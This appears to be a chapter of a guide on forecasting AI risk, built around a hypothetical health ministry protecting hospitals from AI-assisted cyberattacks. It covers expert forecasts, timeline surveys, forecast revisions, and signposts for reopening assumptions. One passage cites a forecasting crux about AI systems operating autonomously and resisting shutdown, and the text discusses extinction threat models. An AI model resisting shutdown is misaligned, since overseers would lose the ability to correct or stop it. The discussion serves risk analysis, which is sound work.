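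The 2026 panel's forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. If progress is slow, the median expert gives a 0.08% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 and 1% by 2050. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1% and 5%. The forecasters' reasons match the hospital calculation, since both optimists and pessimists said faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

The pace of AI progress has a smaller effect on the panel's forecasts of cybercrime, the subject closest to the ministry's question. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Losses more than double even in the slow scenario, so the ministry would have reason to prepare even if it expected slow progress.

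Pace doesn't explain most of the disagreement about the long term, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project from spring 2023 in which 22 people with opposing views worked together for eight weeks. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an almost permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. Over the project, the median fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% in the sceptical group. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement.

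The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find before 2030 that AI systems could operate on their own and resist being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair from the two groups. Its researchers traced much of the disagreement to four longer-term premises:

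- how long AI will take to far exceed people in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone will remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The two groups reached these premises from different starting points. The sceptics generally expected the world to change slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and noted that the arrival of more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The groups' estimates were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction, with medians of 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics.

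This was a small project from before the rapid progress of 2026, and staff at its funder helped choose the concerned participants, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But the project helps explain why more data on AI capabilities may not settle the argument. Two people can agree that rapid progress makes a catastrophe several times as likely and still disagree by a factor of 100 about how likely it is. The ministry's disagreements should be easier to settle, because its question only covers the period to 2029 and concerns a kind of attack that already happens.

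### Reporting ranges and conditions

A range is useful only if readers know what it covers. In the last column of the hospital table, the figures range from 0.18 to 0.75 as one date changes, excluding the case in which criminals lose access. This range isn't a 90% confidence interval, and it depends on the assumption that there are 500 actors, each with a 0.1% yearly chance. If that chance is really 1%, every figure in the table is ten times too low, and if it is 0.01%, every figure is ten times too high.

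When an input is that uncertain, the break-even value may be more useful than a best guess. With perfect defences, paying €5 million to finish six months early is worthwhile if each actor's yearly chance is above 0.05%. If the defences stop 40% of attacks, the chance must be above 0.125%. The ministry's security advisers may be willing to say whether the chance is above or below 0.125% even if they can't estimate it exactly.

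A chart that shows only each expert's best guess also makes the future look more predictable than the experts think it is, because it shows how much they disagree but not how unsure each of them is. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates rare, very large losses, and recommend modelling them separately. For the ministry, that could mean a scenario in which an attack on a shared supplier shuts down forty hospitals at once.

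With the illustrative figures, and with the conditions kept beside the numbers, the ministry's summary could read:

> If criminals can use AI to break into hospital networks by June 2028, and hospitals finish defences that stop 40% of such attacks by December 2028, we expect about 0.55 additional serious attacks by the end of 2029. We expect about 0.2 if AI progresses more slowly and our programme stays on schedule, and 0.75 if the defences are not ready by the end of 2029. All three figures could be wrong by a factor of ten, because we do not know how likely each criminal is to attack.

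## Checking assumptions against events and revising them

The ministry's summary describes what its analysts knew in December 2026. If the time horizon of AI models keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the best models will manage tasks ten times as long by December 2027. If the ministry reopened its analysis only once a year, it could rely on badly outdated figures for months, so it needs to decide in advance which events would make it reopen the analysis sooner.

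### Signposts, owners and triggers

For each load-bearing assumption, the ministry should choose a signpost that it can observe before the assumption fails completely. It should also name an owner to watch the signpost and set a trigger, the value at which the owner must reopen the analysis. Owners are needed because news often reaches people who don't know which assumption it affects. If a security company reports that open-weight models now trail closed ones by three months, the official buying the backups may read the report without realising that the installation timetable assumes a seven-month lag.

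The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe did not agree on how often analysts should update a risk model. They generally agreed that a fixed schedule is not enough by itself, and that substantial new evidence should also prompt an update, such as a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, a new test result, or the failure of a core assumption. Analysts who update only on a schedule may respond too slowly to major changes and do unnecessary work when little has changed. Analysts who have recorded the evidence for each assumption can quickly see which assumptions are affected by news.

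Scheduled checks are still useful as a backup to triggers, because a trigger works only while somebody is watching for it. The trigger's owner may change jobs, or a laboratory may stop publishing the test that a signpost depends on. A short check every three months would catch both problems.

Owners also need access to the evidence. Jackson and colleagues mention incident databases and logs of how attackers use AI models. The ministry has incident records from its own hospitals, but AI companies hold the logs, so it would need an agreement with them. Public forecasts are easier to get. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which leading AI models re-estimate catastrophic risks in near real time. If one of those estimates jumps, an owner has good reason to look for news, but can't tell from the jump alone which assumption failed.

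### How AI researchers' dates have moved

Past forecasts show how much a reasonable assumption can change. Several surveys have asked AI researchers when there will be a 50% chance that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated a 2016 survey with almost identical questions, and another round followed in 2023.

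| Survey | Median date | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The forecast date barely changed between the first two surveys, which were six years apart, but moved 13 years closer in the next survey a year later. An analyst who took the early agreement as a sign of reliability would have been wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to appear in such surveys, and that different wordings produce very different answers.

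The wording of a survey question can move the forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that the 2023 survey gave a median of either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. The earlier date is for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the later one is for machines that could fully automate every occupation. It's hard to see which occupation the first kind of machine couldn't automate, so most of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording. An analyst should therefore be wary of using "2047" as a premise. The 13-year shift is better evidence, because both surveys asked the same question.

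*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence, as of April and May 2026. This isn't comparable with the earlier date of 2047 because the newer definition covers only non-physical work. The 2050 date also assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, which experts gave an 80% chance. Combining the two figures gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and an even chance only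 in the late 2050s.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Short-term forecasts can need revising within weeks. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20, and she had added some hours in case growth was now faster. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that by February this forecast looked much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. She raised her guess to over 100 hours.

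METR's November update found that recent models could finish tasks of about 40 hours. That is at the top of Cotra's first range and well below her second guess. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that forecasters can overcorrect after a surprise.

In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

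Todd compared the forecasts of several groups with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the heads of AI companies had tended to overestimate it. Todd had underestimated it too. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94% by September. He says he didn't know whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The ministry avoids such in-between forecasts by keeping its two doubling times separate.

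### Forecasts that were too fast

Other errors were in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the forecasts of 421 people with what had happened by the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters expected AI to advance quickly, so they weren't typical of the public.

| Question | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 62% | 82% |
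| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The worst benchmark forecast was for hacking, the skill that matters most to hospitals. Some forecasters hadn't extrapolated the trend. Others erred by assuming that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

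In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, *AI 2027*, against events. In that scenario, from the AI Futures Project, AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this estimate to 75%. At 75%, developments that take 12 months in the scenario would take 16.

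Predictions about work and daily life have often expected change too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four of five settled predictions as misses, including the predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The website picks the most prominent predictions, so its count is poor evidence about careful forecasters. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment by now.

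Some predicted harms were late too. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, fearing that people would use it to produce deceptive text on a large scale. It released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Perhaps the delay gave people time to prepare, or perhaps the model was too weak to be worth misusing. OpenAI had listed possible misuses but not how much of each it expected by when, so the lack of strong evidence couldn't show which explanation was right.

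The ministry should correct each assumption separately. Based on this record, it has reason to worry that its first premise, about what AI can do, will come true early, but less reason to expect newcomers to start attacking hospitals as soon as they are able to.

### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. In December 2025, a new version of its forecasting model gave dates about three to five years later than the old one. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would value above all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence in them.

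Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. The term means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Even Kokotajlo, who had been the most bullish of the team, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. The team also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

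Their main evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. The figure is uncertain. METR guessed that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration, and it also thought overall speed-ups of 1.3 and 3 times were possible. With the same 80% share, those speed-ups would change the 1.7 to 1.24 and 2.6.

The forecast doesn't depend entirely on the 80%. Lifland and colleagues found that if the recent pace continued without accelerating, the superhuman researcher would still arrive by about the end of 2027. Another method, which extrapolates staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, gave mid-2028. But several of these methods rely on recent data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

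In August, even the team's most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. A surprise that large is a reason to doubt the model as well as its inputs. For example, an analyst might be 80% sure of a model that gives an event a 4% chance, while the alternative models give it 30%. If the event happens, the analyst should then be only about 35% sure of the first model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion. They also kept using it. They selected the runs that matched METR's estimate, and those runs gave a median of February 2027. That result deserves less weight than the simple extrapolations, because it comes from the fastest runs of a model whose forecast had just been badly wrong.

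*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. If both groups were reacting to METR's findings, an analyst should not count the two revisions as separate evidence.

News like this should trigger a review by the ministry, though the review may not change its decision to start backups at once. A doubling time of 3.6 months already made that necessary, and faster progress only strengthens the case. Faster progress would change the plan for later years, when attackers may have abilities missing from the ministry's forecast.

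### Writing assumptions that can fail

Events can contradict an assumption only if it is specific enough. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Belfer Center, October 2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack using AI may happen, whether by cyber, biological or chemical means. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and ask what caused it. Here the suspected causes are mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments.

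These predictions are about how an attack would happen, so a year without one doesn't test them, but the first attack could contradict several at once. If an analyst is 80% sure of each of nine independent predictions, about two should fail, and there is only a 13% chance that all nine come true. One failed prediction would therefore not be a reason to reject the others.

The ministry can write predictions like these about the first serious AI-assisted attack on one of its hospitals. It might predict that the attackers will use an open-weight model, exploit a flaw that already has a fix, and come in through the hospital's own network. If they come in through a laboratory company instead, the ministry will know that the scope of its analysis was too narrow, which it could not have learned from a simple count of attacks.

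The table applies the same method to five assumptions from the hospital case. All its figures are illustrative. In this example, the ministry starts its 18-month backup programme for 60 hospitals in December 2026, and the test break-in has ten steps. Each assumption's owner is the person who must act.

| Assumption | Signpost | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model can reliably complete the test break-in before December 2027 | Success rate at each step, measured every three months | 80% at every step | The security director brings the forecast date forward and takes the most exposed systems off the internet |
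| Open-weight models trail closed ones by seven months | Time an open-weight model takes to match the best closed one on the ministry's private test | Four months or less | The deputy security director recalculates the exposure window |
| Lack of skill keeps out many would-be attackers | Number of groups attacking hospitals | No rise within a year of an open-weight model that can complete the break-in | The police liaison officer lowers the forecast number of attackers |
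| The share of attempts that succeed stays at three-quarters or more of its December 2026 level | Share of attempts that cause an outage of more than 24 hours, over 12 months | Below three-quarters of that level | The chief analyst reruns the forecast before the ministry signs further contracts |
| Every hospital has new backups by June 2028 | Hospitals that have restored their systems in a test | Fewer than 25 by the end of December 2027, when the plan calls for 30 | The programme manager hires more teams |

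A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will still rarely complete the whole break-in. The first trigger therefore comes well before the model completes half of the break-ins it attempts, which would require a success rate of about 93% per step if the steps are independent.

The fourth signpost covers a full year because small numbers cause false alarms. Suppose hospitals face 40 attempts every three months and 30% of them, or 12, normally succeed. Even if nothing has changed, there is about a 20% chance that nine or fewer will succeed, which is three-quarters of the usual number or less. Over a year, with 160 attempts, the chance of a fall that large is only about 2%, but the ministry learns of a real change later.

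The ministry can accept that delay here because the news would be good. A single bad test result is enough to justify taking an old system off the internet, because the ministry can reconnect it the next week if the decision was wrong. But cancelling backups because of one quiet season could leave hospitals exposed for a year or more.

### When nothing happens

Analysts can't check a model of an AI catastrophe against past cases, as engineers can with a flood model. Jackson and colleagues point out that the catastrophes AI risk models describe haven't happened, and that the models are meant to help prevent them. They suggest testing parts of a model instead. For example, a trial can measure how much AI helps novice hackers, and analysts can compare the result with the figure in their model before they update it. The ministry could test its own defences in the same way by asking one hospital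 to restore its records from a backup and timing the work.

A period without additional attacks is weak evidence of safety, and sometimes it is no evidence. In the ministry's main calculation, criminals can't use the new capability until month 18. An optimist and a pessimist would both expect no additional attacks before then, so seeing none shouldn't change either one's mind.

A few months without an additional attack are only weak evidence against a moderate estimate of the risk AI adds. The ministry expected 0.25 additional attacks in the six months before its defences are ready. If that estimate is right, there is a 78% chance of no additional attack in that time. Someone who first thought the estimate and "AI adds no attacks" equally likely should still give the estimate a 44% chance after six months without one. If the estimate were ten times as high, its chance would fall from 50%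 to about 8%. Quiet months can therefore count heavily against the most alarming forecasts long before they do so against moderate ones. In practice the evidence is weaker, because the ministry can't easily tell which attacks AI added, and some of the quiet may be the result of defences that worked.

### Explaining failures away

People are good at defending an assumption that has failed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political experts for about two decades. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that experts whose predictions had failed usually said that they had been right but early, that the event had almost happened, or that something unforeseeable had prevented it.

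Any of these explanations can be true, which makes it hard to tell when one is being misused. Todd, for example, notes that *AI 2027* described the single course of events its authors thought most likely, and that their median dates were later. This is a valid distinction, and it makes the slower pace weaker evidence against their forecast. But it can excuse almost any delay unless they also say which dates would count against the forecast.

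The ministry can make failed assumptions harder to excuse by writing down in advance what would count as a failure and having someone other than the assumption's owner judge whether it has happened. The judge can ask whether the owner would have accepted the same excuse for an error in the opposite direction. If no model has completed the test break-in by December 2027 and the owner says it is only delayed, the ministry should ask for a new date and lower confidence. It should keep the old entry beside the new one so that later readers can see the pattern after two or three delays.
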